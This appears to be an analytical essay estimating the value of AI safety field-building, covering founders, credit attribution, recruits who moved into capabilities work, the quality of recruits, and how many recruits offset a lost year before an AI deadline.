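Kidd thinks the field should respond by producing more founders. He offers a possible goal of making it 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. At his figure of 25%, it would be only six times larger. He argues that hiring one more researcher at an existing organization doesn't change the growth rate, but founding an organization or a training programme might.

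In his post he gives several reasons why there are too few founders. People who worry about catastrophe tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, while founders need to be comfortable taking risks. Researchers have higher status than founders and often better pay, and career advisers have promoted research much more than founding. Funders sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations. He also says programmes such as BlueDot and MATS came later than the field needed them.

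On the podcast, Kidd adds that a researcher can get noticed by publishing a very good paper, but founders have no such standard route. They need references from well-known researchers and usually a grant covering three to six months, enough to build a first version. Kidd says his own success depended on this kind of help. He thinks he would have struggled to make the connections that allowed MATS to grow without a workshop in Berkeley in the winter of 2021–22.

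A rough calculation supports his view that jobs are a constraint. Out of 100 MATS alumni, about 80 work in safety and about 10 have co-founded something. If they founded in pairs, they started five organizations. If each of these employs ten people, the alumni have created 50 jobs, or about 60% of the number they fill. If each employed sixteen, the alumni would have created as many jobs as they took, and MATS could keep placing people without relying on jobs created by others. Neither staff number comes from data, and some of the start-ups sell products that not everyone would call safety work. But the calculation shows why a small change in the number or size of new organizations could matter so much.

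Kidd's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He calls the post "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like, and says that he co-wrote it with ChatGPT and is a founder himself. In a reply, Nanda agrees that the field needs more good founders but doesn't want to push junior people towards founding, because founders constantly have to make difficult judgements without a mentor or much clear feedback. He also struggles to think of organizations that went well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another reader asked whether Apollo had one at the start. Kidd named its chief operating officer, but the reader replied that the officer didn't seem to have any experience in AI safety. Apollo looks like an exception to the pattern Nanda describes, though Hobbhahn had spent years preparing and had finished MATS.

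Bergal claims more broadly that many of the people large safety organizations are now hiring for technical or policy work could found or help run a field-building organization, and would achieve more that way. She calls her argument about the talented friend the naive case, and relies on the surveys and career stories to show that such persuasion often works.

Some of the people she consulted are more cautious than she is. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said he didn't know how many of those recent hires could do it. He compared MATS, which trains many people, with Redwood, which does research itself, as ways of getting more safety research done. He finds it very unclear which is better, but considers MATS at least competitive and says anyone who had advised against working on it early would have been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thinks researchers should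 spend more of their time on field-building. This fits Ord's old point that a movement recruits better if it also does the work it exists to do.

One commenter on Bergal's essay expects much more funding soon, especially from donors at Anthropic. If that happens, good projects and people to run them would be scarcer than money, and a founder would be worth more than when funders are turning good proposals away.

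### Dividing the credit

Both the surveys and the stories rely on people saying what made the difference, and most people name several things. For example, a recruit might work in the field for ten years after a book made them worry about AI, a student group kept them interested, a grant let them leave their job, and a fellowship got them hired. If any one of these had been missing, they would never have joined.

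As with Apollo, each of the four influences can get counterfactual credit for all the work. Their credit then adds up to 40 researcher-years, although the recruit does only 10.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares always add up to the total. In the calculation, the four influences arrive one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the work it adds when it arrives. Its share is the average of that credit over all possible orders. When all four are necessary, only the last to arrive adds anything. Each is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 2.5 researcher-years.

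The two methods also differ when influences can replace each other. Suppose that the grant and the fellowship were both necessary, but either the book or the group would have been enough to get the recruit interested. The book's counterfactual credit is then zero, because the group would have been enough without it. The group's credit is zero for the same reason, although the recruit would not have joined without at least one of them. Of the 24 possible orders of the four influences, the grant completes a sufficient set in 10, the fellowship in 10, and the book and the group in 2 each.

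| Influence | All four necessary: counterfactual credit | All four necessary: Shapley credit | Book or group enough: counterfactual credit | Book or group enough: Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Student group | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Grant | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Fellowship | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Counterfactual credit is the right measure for someone deciding what to do, but not for adding up what many people did. If the group, the grant and the fellowship will be there anyway, giving a friend the book adds ten researcher-years, and Bergal's argument about the friend holds. But if each of the four influences came from a different early member of the field, a model that counts a whole recruit for each of them would overstate growth from within by a factor of four. In a total, the person who gave the friend the book should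 get about a quarter of a career, so the multiplier is about 1.25 instead of 2.

Shapley credit has its own problems. The shares depend on which conditions are listed. Adding the recruit's own determination as a fifth necessary condition would cut every share to 2, and adding the release of ChatGPT would cut it again. Calculating the shares properly also requires knowing whether the recruit would have joined with the book and the grant but without the fellowship, and the same for every other combination. No survey collects these answers, and few people could give them.

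Such overlap is common. Bergal's 329 respondents mentioned the influences on her list 426 times, an average of more than one each. More than a fifth of the alumni in Clay's data had been on at least two fellowships, and each fellowship can count them among its successes.

### What growth rate this supports

The survey and the alumni figures together give a rough estimate of the internal growth rate. The estimate uses the share of new arrivals whom existing members brought in and the rate at which people leave.

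The share is a third if the survey's credit is divided equally, and 60% if the programmes that Coefficient Giving funded get full credit. Giving full credit to every influence from within the field would raise it further, but the way Bergal's team found its respondents is a reason to lower it. A departure rate of 10% a year seems reasonable. It follows if 20% of MATS's alumni are outside the field and the typical one finished about two years earlier, although some of that 20% never entered the field.

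The table applies these numbers to the three observed growth rates. At 21% growth, for example, members who bring in 60% of arrivals add about 19% a year, or about 9% after departures.

| Observed growth a year | Internal growth if members bring in a third | Internal growth if members bring in 60% | Researcher-years from one recruit over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0% | 9% | 10 to 16 |
| 31% | 4% | 15% | 12 to 21 |
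| 45% | 8% | 23% | 15 to 33 |

The programmes' own numbers provide another check. If MATS trains two cohorts of 120 a year and 80% stay, it supplies about 190 people. If a fifth of them would never have joined otherwise, the same share as in BlueDot's course, MATS adds about 38 people a year, or 3 to 4% of a field of 1,100. Other programmes add people too, and MATS also contributes by speeding up people who would have joined anyway, but replacing the 10% who leave each year would take about three programmes as productive as MATS.

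An internal growth rate of about 5 to 10% a year therefore seems most reasonable, with 15% possible if the field has grown at 31% or more. At 5 to 10%, one recruit leads to about 13 to 17 researcher-years over ten years, a multiplier of 1.3 to 1.7. This is towards the bottom of the range that the timing of the field's growth allowed, mainly because people leave.

These rates are averages over very unequal careers. Kidd's decision to send the MATS organizers a document may have added dozens of researchers to the field, while most people who joined in the same year probably have multipliers close to 1. A few writers have had similarly large effects. If Yudkowsky gets a quarter of the credit for each of the 37 people who named his writing, he accounts for about nine careers in a sample of 329, not counting anyone those people later recruited.

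## Recruits who sped up AI, and the dispute over quality

The estimate of 13 to 17 researcher-years per recruit counts everyone a recruit brings in as a gain. But the argument that AI will be enormously powerful makes some people want to build it, and they can recruit colleagues too. Harm can therefore compound as well as benefit, so a recruit with a large multiplier can do a lot of damage.

Adam Scholl describes such a case in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. From 2018 to 2020 he helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recruit at its AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops, largely because he was excited about multiplier effects. His clearest effect was on a participant who at first seemed quite uninterested in AI safety but had decided to work on it by the end of their conversations. A few months later this person left a job outside machine learning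 to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and had been doing it ever since.

Scholl guesses that the workshops were net positive and thinks they probably also had helpful multiplier effects. One participant is very little evidence about a whole programme, but Scholl's explanation of what went wrong applies much more widely. Someone who changes a stranger's career in a few conversations knows little about that person's goals and has almost no control over what they do next. Recruiting is attractive because a few hours can change a career, but such brief contact also makes the result hard to predict. Scholl adds that the people who are easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused about what would help.

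### Safety years minus capabilities years

Let S be the safety researcher-years that follow from one recruit, and C the capabilities researcher-years. Then

net researcher-years = S − wC

where the weight, w, is the number of safety researcher-years needed to make up for one capabilities researcher-year. Dividing the result by the recruit's own years gives a signed multiplier, which can be negative.

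Suppose 100 recruits each work for ten years and recruit nobody. If 95 do safety research and five do capabilities work, S is 950 and C is 50. The net total is 900 with a weight of 1, but zero with a weight of 19. In this simple case, the net total is zero when the weight equals the ratio of safety recruits to capabilities recruits.

Nobody has measured w, the harm done by one more capabilities researcher as a fraction of the good done by one more safety researcher. In 2023 MATS estimated that one more typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, which makes w about 0.1 to 0.2. MATS reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things that hardly matter, such as image generation, and that safety research has more easy problems left. A later MATS comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* puts the number of capabilities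 researchers closer to 100, which makes w about 0.01. If either estimate is right, a programme could send half its people into capabilities work and still do more good than harm.

These are guesses by people who run a training programme, and they concern the median capabilities researcher. Scholl's participant joined a frontier company, one of the few that build the most capable models. A strong researcher there may speed up AI as much as dozens of people working on image generation, so the relevant weight could be far higher.

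### Where MATS alumni work

Kidd told Scholl that about 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work at frontier companies, and that very few work at OpenAI in any role. Another 22% do safety work at for-profit companies. The table compares his estimate with the other available figures and shows how heavily the capabilities work would have to be weighted to cancel out the safety work.

| Count | Safety | Capabilities | Weight at which they cancel |
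|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd's estimate for MATS alumni | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| MATS survey of 2024 | 56 people | 1 person | 56 |
| The same survey with two late replies | 56 people | 3 people | 19 |
| Clay's estimate for nine fellowships | 80% | 4.5% | 18 |
| Comment from MATS | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The MATS survey found that one of its 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on capabilities. In a correction, MATS explained that two more had replied too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the main stage of building a model. Another described their work as both alignment and pretraining, and the third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. The count could therefore range from one to three, depending on how strictly capabilities work is defined. Clay's figure of about 30 people covers everyone at a frontier company who was not explicitly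 on a safety team. If 80% of alumni work on safety, the ratio of 8 to 1 implies that around 10% work on capabilities, so it may include capabilities jobs at other companies.

None of these figures account for what people would have done otherwise. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have ended up in AI anyway, and 41% of that summer's fellows said they might otherwise have worked at a tech company. If so, the programme caused few of the capabilities careers and may have prevented some. But it didn't cause all of the safety careers either. If a programme adds only 27% of its alumni's safety work, as in the earlier estimate for BlueDot, but causes all of their capabilities work, the cancelling weight for Kidd's figures drops from 40 to about 11.

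The 22% are harder to classify. Scholl wrote that he would be very alarmed by the number of alumni working on safety at for-profit companies. Kidd partly agrees. When MIRI ran the AIRCS workshops, people in AI safety did not yet regard OpenAI as a pariah, and he thinks they could come to see some of the companies that MATS alumni now join the same way. Another commenter objects to using charitable money to train staff for some of the richest companies in the world.

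A year of safety work at a company can also speed up AI directly. If the speedup equals a tenth of a year of capabilities work, the 2% rises to 4.2% and the cancelling weight falls to 19. If it equals half a year, the weight falls to about 6.

### Safety research that produced chatbots

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that these side effects have been large. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, pushed to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly on the grounds that alignment research needed better models. Paul Christiano, then the field's most influential advocate of studying ordinary machine-learning systems, worked with others there on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He intended it as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. Ngo says that most of the later steps never happened, but that the technique became a standard way of making language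 models useful.

ChatGPT drew on this work. Some alignment researchers joined WebGPT, a project to let a model search the internet, because they thought it would make models more honest. A team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". DeepMind followed a similar path after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. He and a colleague started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, in 2020, and he then led Sparrow, a version trained with human feedback. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said that a real chatbot had needed this kind of training.

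Christiano thinks the method mattered much less than this story suggests. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo responds by citing an OpenAI experiment in which raters preferred a model trained with human feedback to one over 100 times its size that had been trained only on examples. The smaller model was trained on the preferences of such raters, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. The experiment shows the method made models more pleasant to use, but not how much longer it would have taken to develop a popular chatbot without it.

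Christiano also argued that some early progress slows later progress, because companies use up the easy improvements sooner. If that is right, part of the lost time comes back before the deadline. Ngo objects that safety researchers made this argument about nearly everything they wanted to speed up, from algorithms to investment, and always assumed that something else would hold progress back. If companies can speed up all of these at once, little of the time comes back.

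Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI for years, so he has good evidence about what people said there, but he infers their real motives mostly from what they did later. The weight doesn't depend on motives, though, because sincere safety researchers who built the first useful chatbots would have shortened the time available just as much.

### The companies as a result of field-building

A commenter on Bergal's essay goes further, saying that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of field-building around existential risk, and that counting them would probably make field-building "strongly net negative to date". The commenter is unsure whether they should count.

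The claim that safety recruits sped up AI has some merit. Ngo writes that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was an early LessWrong member who had given talks warning about the risks of general AI. Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky connects OpenAI to the same ideas.

Bergal replied that anyone who holds field-building responsible for the AI companies should also credit it with the broader movement concerned with catastrophic risks. She thinks the world would be worse off without this movement. AI would have arrived somewhat later, but people would have faced it more blindly and with less useful time to prepare, because she doubts the extra years would have gone into much that helped. She also expects new recruits to speed up AI much less than early ones did, because AI attracts so much money and interest for other reasons.

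Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, gave a similar but less confident reply. He finds it plausible, though not obvious, that the total effect is strongly negative. He counts as benefits a public record of people who worried about AI long before it was fashionable, and a body of thought that others now use to decide what to do. He thinks these may outweigh the harm from the companies. But he thinks most field-building undermines what the best of it achieved, because it sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves.

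Their point about consistency is correct, but it doesn't show whether the total is positive. Counting broadly means including both a large, uncertain harm and a large, uncertain benefit, and neither Bergal nor Habryka estimates the size of either. Some of the benefits Habryka lists also depend on what people do with them. A good understanding of the risk, for example, is worth a lot only if governments and companies act on it in time.

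The harm depends on what would have happened without the companies. Ngo rejects the claim, which he attributes to the journalist Karen Hao, that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because computing power was getting cheaper anyway. A founder may therefore have brought AI forward by a few years, much as an extra recruit moves a growth curve earlier. But Ngo also points out that when safety researchers at one company said someone else would do the work if they didn't, that person was most likely a safety researcher at another company. If any one of the three companies would have been enough to start the race, removing just one would not have prevented it, as with the book and the student group that could replace each other, but removing all three would have.

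One rare founder can outweigh many ordinary careers. Suppose that one early recruit in a thousand founds a company that employs 1,000 capabilities researchers for five years. That is 5,000 researcher-years, or five per recruit. If each recruit also leads to about 15 years of safety research, the company cancels the benefit of that research if a year of capabilities work does three times as much harm as a year of safety work does good. If nine tenths of the company's staff would have done similar work elsewhere, the harm has to be 30 times as large as the good.

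The same risk affects safety organizations, which Kidd wants more people to found. He knows of about 150 organizations that promote safety and only two start-ups from the AI safety community that sell training tasks to AI companies. Habryka expects many more such start-ups and offered to bet on it. A commenter on Kidd's post says that investors like founders who take risks because a company can lose only what its investors put in, whereas a safety organization that goes wrong can do unlimited harm. Kidd thinks large harm is unlikely unless someone founds another frontier AI company or an advocacy group that discredits the cause.

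### How fast the other side grows

If capabilities recruits bring in others faster than safety recruits do, they can eventually outnumber safety recruits even if they start as a small share. A reader of McAleese's 2025 count guessed that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for technical safety. The reader cited as evidence that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers had doubled every two years.

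Over four years, OpenAI's growth works out to about 78% a year and a tripling to about 32%, while a doubling of papers every two years is 41% a year. Company headcounts include salespeople and lawyers, so they are a poor measure of the number of researchers. Conference figures are a better one, and they give 24–26% a year for AI research as a whole, though companies don't publish everything they do. Kidd writes that frontier companies have grown by a factor of two to three a year since 2022, but he doesn't say what he is measuring, and OpenAI's staff grew more slowly than that. The capabilities field has probably grown by 25–40% a year, with the leading companies growing faster. The safety field may have grown by 31% a year or more, because McAleese's method understates its growth, so it is not clear that safety has fallen behind.

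These observed rates also need correcting for outside inflow. Companies hire because investors give them money, so one more engineer at OpenAI doesn't make the field proportionally larger. The internal rate for an ordinary employee must be far below 35%, though it could be higher for a founder or someone whose research attracts investors.

Incentives also favour the capabilities side. A commenter from the research group ACS recalls on Ngo's post that in early 2023 its members discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. They published none of these ideas because doing so would obviously have advanced capabilities. The group then struggled to keep people and get funding, and the commenter thinks it might well have grown if it had published them.

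The table shows the net multiplier after ten years in a scenario where 98 of 100 recruits do safety work and the other two do capabilities work. The group that traces back to the 98 grows by 10% a year, the upper end of the range that seemed most reasonable.

| Weight (w) | Capabilities recruits bring in nobody | Their group grows 10% a year | Their group grows 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
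| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −4.7 |

With a weight of 1 or less, the two capabilities recruits hardly matter. With 35% growth, a weight of about 13 cancels the safety work within ten years, and a weight of just over 2 does so within twenty. People who agree on every headcount can therefore disagree about whether the net effect is positive.

### The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers

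Another commenter on Bergal's essay defends field-building with hypothetical numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio is 10 to 1. A programme that adds 500 people to each side changes it to 10,500 to 1,500, or 7 to 1. So even a programme that loses half its recruits to capabilities work seems to help.

To see whether the ratio is what matters, suppose the deadline arrives after another 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, that takes ten years, and the safety field does 10,000 researcher-years of work in that time. With 10,500, the deadline comes nearly six months sooner, but 1,500 safety researchers now do about 14,300 researcher-years, or 43% more. In this model, each added researcher-year of capabilities work removes a tenth of a safety researcher-year, so the ratio argument amounts to setting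 w at 0.1, close to the figure from MATS. If the safety field is growing, w is higher, because the lost months come at the end, when the field is largest.

The conclusion also depends on the 500 new capabilities researchers being average. If each speeds up AI as much as ten average ones, the deadline arrives after six years and eight months. The 1,500 safety researchers then do 10,000 researcher-years of work, exactly as much as the original 1,000 would have done, but the deadline comes more than three years sooner. Recruits from the safety field might well be better than average at speeding up AI. Ngo argues that most capabilities researchers follow local incentives, and that this is a key reason the alignment community has had outsized influence.

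Some things also take time no matter how many researchers work on them. Laws take years to pass, and some research has to wait for earlier results. For those, the ratio is irrelevant because extra researchers can't make up for the lost months. Bergal's doubt that society would have used extra time well is therefore central to her view. Someone who expects a slower arrival of AI to bring better laws will value the same few months much more.

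One commenter replied to the ratio argument that some alignment research should count as capabilities work. This research makes current models behave well enough to sell, without solving the problem for much more capable ones, and the commenter thinks it may do more harm than good. If half of the 500 safety recruits did this kind of work and were counted as capabilities researchers, the ratio would still improve, from 10 to 1 to 8.6 to 1. It would get worse only if more than about four in five of them did.

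### Has the quality of recruits fallen?

Even if every recruit stays in safety, the later ones may be worth less than the early ones. Kidd writes in his post that he doesn't understand why people worry about this. If many weak candidates arrive, he argues, programmes and funders can set high standards, and forums can change their moderation. He adds that growth might even raise average quality, because most smart people don't work on AI safety. He also mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field, and notes that AI companies kept growing without worrying about dilution.

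Habryka disagrees that the field can simply filter people out. In his view, applicants who don't get the resources they think they deserve start working against the people who judge them. They learn what evaluators look for and imitate it, so every signal of talent becomes less reliable. In the worst case, capable groups try to weaken the field's judgement to get in. He compares this to the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd answered that he doesn't feel much pressure from rejected applicants and that MATS has raised its standards with every programme for four years.

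Habryka replied that the median quality of MATS participants had very obviously gone down over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of the programme half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagrees, and cited a falling acceptance rate, rising mentor ratings and coding test scores, and better job placements.

Habryka pointed out that the acceptance rate doesn't settle the dispute, because more people trying to game the selection would also lower it. The coding test is weak evidence too, because its scores didn't predict mentors' ratings. Mentors' ratings are the best of Kidd's measures, but Habryka suspects they rose because more mentors now want only machine-learning skill. To test this, he asked for plots of each mentor's ratings over time. Kidd didn't have them but agreed that Habryka was basically correct. Many mentors now care mainly about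 how well someone carries out research, which Kidd considers an advantage.

MATS asks mentors to rate fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with its mission. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor for overall quality explains 60–80% of the variation in these ratings. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments probably also gives them a higher rating for understanding AI risk, so a rise in the ratings isn't enough to tell whether that understanding has improved. In summer 2023, mentors gave 94% of fellows at least 7 out of 10 for their enthusiasm about continuing the research, which leaves little room to detect any improvement since.

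The most useful evidence comes from a participant who attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes and guesses that quality fell slightly. The fourth had a few people who were more impressive than almost anyone in the eighth, but also more who were very incompetent. Some people in the later cohort had apparently never thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. In an informal poll, a significant minority had preordered Yudkowsky's new book. This participant's account fits both sides' claims better than either side's own evidence does. Stricter selection could have removed the weakest people while the programme also lost some of the most unusual ones. If a few outstanding people do most of the valuable work, the field could be worse off even though its typical member is more competent.

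Another commenter suggests that cohorts would change because people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first programmes, leaving fewer of them for the later ones. Redwood had already made the point that the easiest recruits come first, and this can happen without anyone gaming the system.

Habryka and Kidd also want different people. Habryka is very pessimistic about recruiting researchers who don't care deeply about existential risk, while Kidd wants people who can run experiments and thinks they can learn strategy on the job. A MATS mentor who joined the discussion was not convinced by either standard and would rather find people who want to understand intelligence deeply. The mentor saw few projects with that aim at the programme's latest poster session. Fellows have three months and need something to show employers, which favours quick results over slow thinking.

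### How falling quality enters the formula

Suppose that each member brings in others at a yearly rate h and that members leave at a yearly rate d, so that the internal growth rate a is h − d. If each recruit is worth only a fraction q of the person who recruited them, and the same happens at every later step, the total value of the group grows at the rate

qh − d

instead of h − d. Falling quality affects only new arrivals, while departures continue as before. With h at 20% and d at 10%, a group with constant quality grows by 10% a year in value. If q is 0.8, the rate is 6%, and if q is 0.5, the group's value doesn't grow at all, although its headcount still grows by 10%.

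| Quality of each recruit relative to their recruiter (q) | Quality-adjusted researcher-years in 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19 | 84 |
| 1 | 17 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |

The first row matches Kidd's hope that new people will be better than existing ones. Over ten years a moderate decline makes little difference, because few people are more than one or two steps from the original recruit. Over twenty years the decline matters more, but even the bottom row is positive.

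Habryka's worry is harder to fit into q because he thinks weak recruits make other members less effective. Another commenter notes that filtering applicants takes skilled people's time, and that stricter filtering misses more good candidates. The same commenter compares fast growth to Eternal September, the name for newcomers joining a community too quickly to absorb its knowledge and culture. If the field grows by 21% a year and loses 10% of its members, about a quarter of the people in it at any time arrived within the past year. Growing a hundredfold in eight years, the upper end of Kidd's goal, would raise that to about half, and many of the people teaching the newcomers would have joined only a year earlier.

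Quality may also affect how many recruits end up in capabilities work. Someone who doesn't care much about the risk has less reason to refuse a better-paid job building models. If the share of recruits who take such jobs rose from 2% to 5%, then with a weight of 10 and a capabilities group growing by 35% a year, the net multiplier would fall from 0.4 to −1.6. The published figures on alumni don't show whether fellows who cared less about existential risk were more likely to leave for capabilities work.

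## How the multiplier changes the trade between time and researchers

Losing the last year before the deadline costs about N(T) researcher-years, where N(T) is the size of the field at that date. If each early recruit leads to R researcher-years, counting the people who join because of them, the exchange rate is

recruits needed per lost year = N(T) / R

If a recruit brings in nobody, R equals T, the number of years left. If the recruit's group grows exponentially at the internal rate a, R equals (e^(aT) − 1)/a.

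If a field grows from 60 to 600 people in twelve years, or about 21% a year, losing the final year removes about 600 researcher-years. Without compounding, each recruit from the start of the period adds 12 researcher-years, so it takes 50 of them to make up the loss. If a third of the growth is internal, each adds 18, so it takes 33. If all the growth is internal, each adds 47, so it takes 13.

At an internal growth rate of 5 to 10% a year, the range supported by the surveys and alumni figures, each recruit yields 16 to 22 researcher-years and the exchange rate is 27 to 37.

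The formula is slightly off for a period as long as a year, because the field is still growing during its last year and the recruits lose that year too. Allowing for both changes the three results to 50, 34 and 14. These changes are well within the uncertainty of everything else.

### Why the lowest figure is one year's growth

The field in the example grows from 60 to about 73 people in its first year. If all growth is internal, and so depends only on the field's size, starting with 13 more people keeps the field a year ahead. Those 13 recruits therefore make up for a lost year, and the field reaches 600 people after eleven years, just in time for the earlier deadline.

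It misses only its first year, when 60 to 73 people would have done about 66 researcher-years of work. Replacing that work takes one or two more recruits, so the more careful answer is 14.

If all growth is internal, fairly few recruits can therefore make up for a lost year, however large the field eventually becomes. The table shows how the exchange rate changes with the time between the recruits' arrival and the deadline, if the field starts at 60 and keeps growing by 21%.

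| Years until the deadline | Field at the deadline | No internal growth | A third internal | All internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 190 | 32 | 26 | 17 |
| 12 | 600 | 50 | 33 | 13 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 105 | 56 | 12 |

The highest estimate is about twice the lowest with six years to go, and nearly nine times the lowest with eighteen. As the deadline moves further away, the highest estimate rises and the lowest falls. If recruits don't compound, a longer wait raises the value of the final year much faster than it raises the value of each recruit.

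### If the newcomers arrive early too

The figures of 50 and 33 assume that outsiders join on fixed dates, whatever happens in AI. But many of them join because of what AI can do. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, the people who joined AI safety because of it would probably have joined about a year earlier too.

Suppose that AI is a year ahead from the start of the example, and that the whole outside inflow also arrives a year sooner. The field then begins with 60 people at a stage of AI development where it would otherwise have had 73. Thirteen recruits close that gap, and it stays closed because the field is then the same size, with the same inflow and internal growth. The only other loss is the first year's work. Making up for it takes another six recruits if they bring in nobody, four if a third of the growth is internal and two if all of it is, so the totals are 19, 17 and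 14.

The multiplier hardly matters in this version. With a low internal share, each recruit adds less, but faster AI also brings most of the field in sooner, so losing a year does less harm. Without this earlier arrival, a low internal share makes the lost year look like a large loss.

The truth is probably in between. Jobs at AI companies follow progress in AI closely, but government institutes take time to set up, and a student who becomes worried still has to finish a degree. If the speed-up comes late, such as in year eleven when the deadline was expected in year twelve, hardly anyone has time to join sooner, and the original figures apply.

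### Does lost time grow as well?

Recruits bring in more recruits, and *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, argues that a small speed-up in AI compounds too. Progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out, and the post contends that a slight early push can bring catastrophe significantly closer.

A commenter pointed out that the push in the post's graph was not slight, since it equalled a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. If capabilities grow exponentially, a push brings catastrophe closer by exactly the time everyone else would have needed to make the same progress. A discovery that saves the AI companies a month in 2015 therefore brings catastrophe one month sooner. Conjecture replied that a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment will lead to much more than that ten years later if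 the investment compounds at 20% a year. But other people's investment would compound too, so the discovery still gives a head start of fixed length unless it changes the growth rate itself.

In the simplest model, the number of recruits grows while the lost time stays fixed, which favours recruiting. But the lost month is the final one, when the field is largest.

Some of the lost time may also be regained later. In the comments, Paul Christiano said that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year better today would bring the deadline forward by only half a year, because computing power, training and product development also take time. That would halve every exchange rate above.

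A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies technological change, had looked for this pattern in data on AI and other technologies, and found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. If that holds for AI, none of the lost time is recovered. The commenter called the work "super preliminary", with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends in it had also not started to slow, and Christiano's effect should be strongest once they do.

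### When more researchers add less

So far we have assumed that a researcher-year has the same value in a field of 600 as in a field of 60. There are two ways to relax this assumption, and they have different effects.

Returns may diminish with the total amount of work done before the deadline, as in Cotton-Barratt's models. This doesn't change the exchange rate between time and researchers. The years of work lost at the end and the years that recruits add count toward the same total, so diminishing returns reduce the value of both equally.

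Returns may instead diminish with the number of people working at the same time, for example because they duplicate each other's work or compete for the same few mentors. Suppose the field's yearly progress is proportional to the logarithm of its size, N. One more person then adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/N, which is about ten times as much in a field of 60 as in a field of 600.

If all growth is internal, the recruit's group grows exactly as fast as the field and always makes up one sixtieth of it. It therefore adds the same amount every year, 1/60, for a total of 12/60, or 0.2. A recruit who brings in nobody is one person in a growing field, so their yearly contribution shrinks from 1/60 to 1/600. Over the twelve years it adds up to

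(1 − e^(−gT)) / (g × N0) = 0.078

where N0 is the starting size and g, the observed growth rate, is 0.19. Compounding therefore multiplies the recruit's value by about 2.6, compared with 3.9 when every researcher-year counts equally. If a third of the growth is internal, the factor falls from 1.5 to 1.3. Most of the work that compounding adds comes late, when the field is crowded.

The logarithm is awkward for valuing the lost year because the answer depends on the field size at which progress is assumed to be zero. Treating progress as proportional to a power of the field's size avoids this problem. In their model of AI safety spending, Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling research spending in a year produces 23% more research, which corresponds to a power of 0.3. They give a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.6. If 0.3 also holds for people, replacing the lost year takes 67 recruits without compounding,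 49 if a third of the growth is internal, and 23 if all of it is.

All three figures are higher than before. A lost year removes everything the field would have done, including the work of its most useful people, while an extra recruit adds only the work of one more person. In a field of 600, with a power of 0.3, the last person to join contributes less than a third as much as the average member.

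### Why a year near the end may be worth more

Christiano also argued that time later is significantly more valuable than time now, because as the danger gets closer, people invest more in safety, society adapts faster, and research becomes much more useful. He thought that most of the safety community's work in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, although the average gap might be smaller. This is a version of the nearsightedness that Ord described.

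The effect on the exchange rate isn't obvious, because the final year becomes more valuable, but so does most of the work that an early recruit leads to. Suppose that the value of a researcher-year rises at a constant percentage rate from a tenth of its final value to the full amount over the twelve years. Measured in final-year researcher-years, a recruit who brings in nobody now adds 4.7 instead of 12. If a third of the growth is internal, a recruit adds 8, and if all of it is, 26. The lost year is still worth about 600.

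| Assumption | No internal growth | A third internal | All internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every researcher-year counts equally | 50 | 33 | 13 |
| Diminishing returns (power of 0.3) | 67 | 49 | 23 |
| Value of work rises tenfold | 128 | 75 | 23 |
| Recruits join three years before the deadline, equal value | 200 | 181 | 148 |
| Recruits join three years before the deadline, value rises tenfold | 263 | 236 | 189 |

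The table gives the number of recruits needed to make up for the lost final year. When later researcher-years are worth more, compounding multiplies a recruit's contribution by 5.5 instead of 3.9 if all growth is internal. But the value of the lost year rises even more, so replacing it takes roughly twice as many recruits. The final year accounts for about 32% of the value of the field's work, compared with 19% when every researcher-year counts equally.

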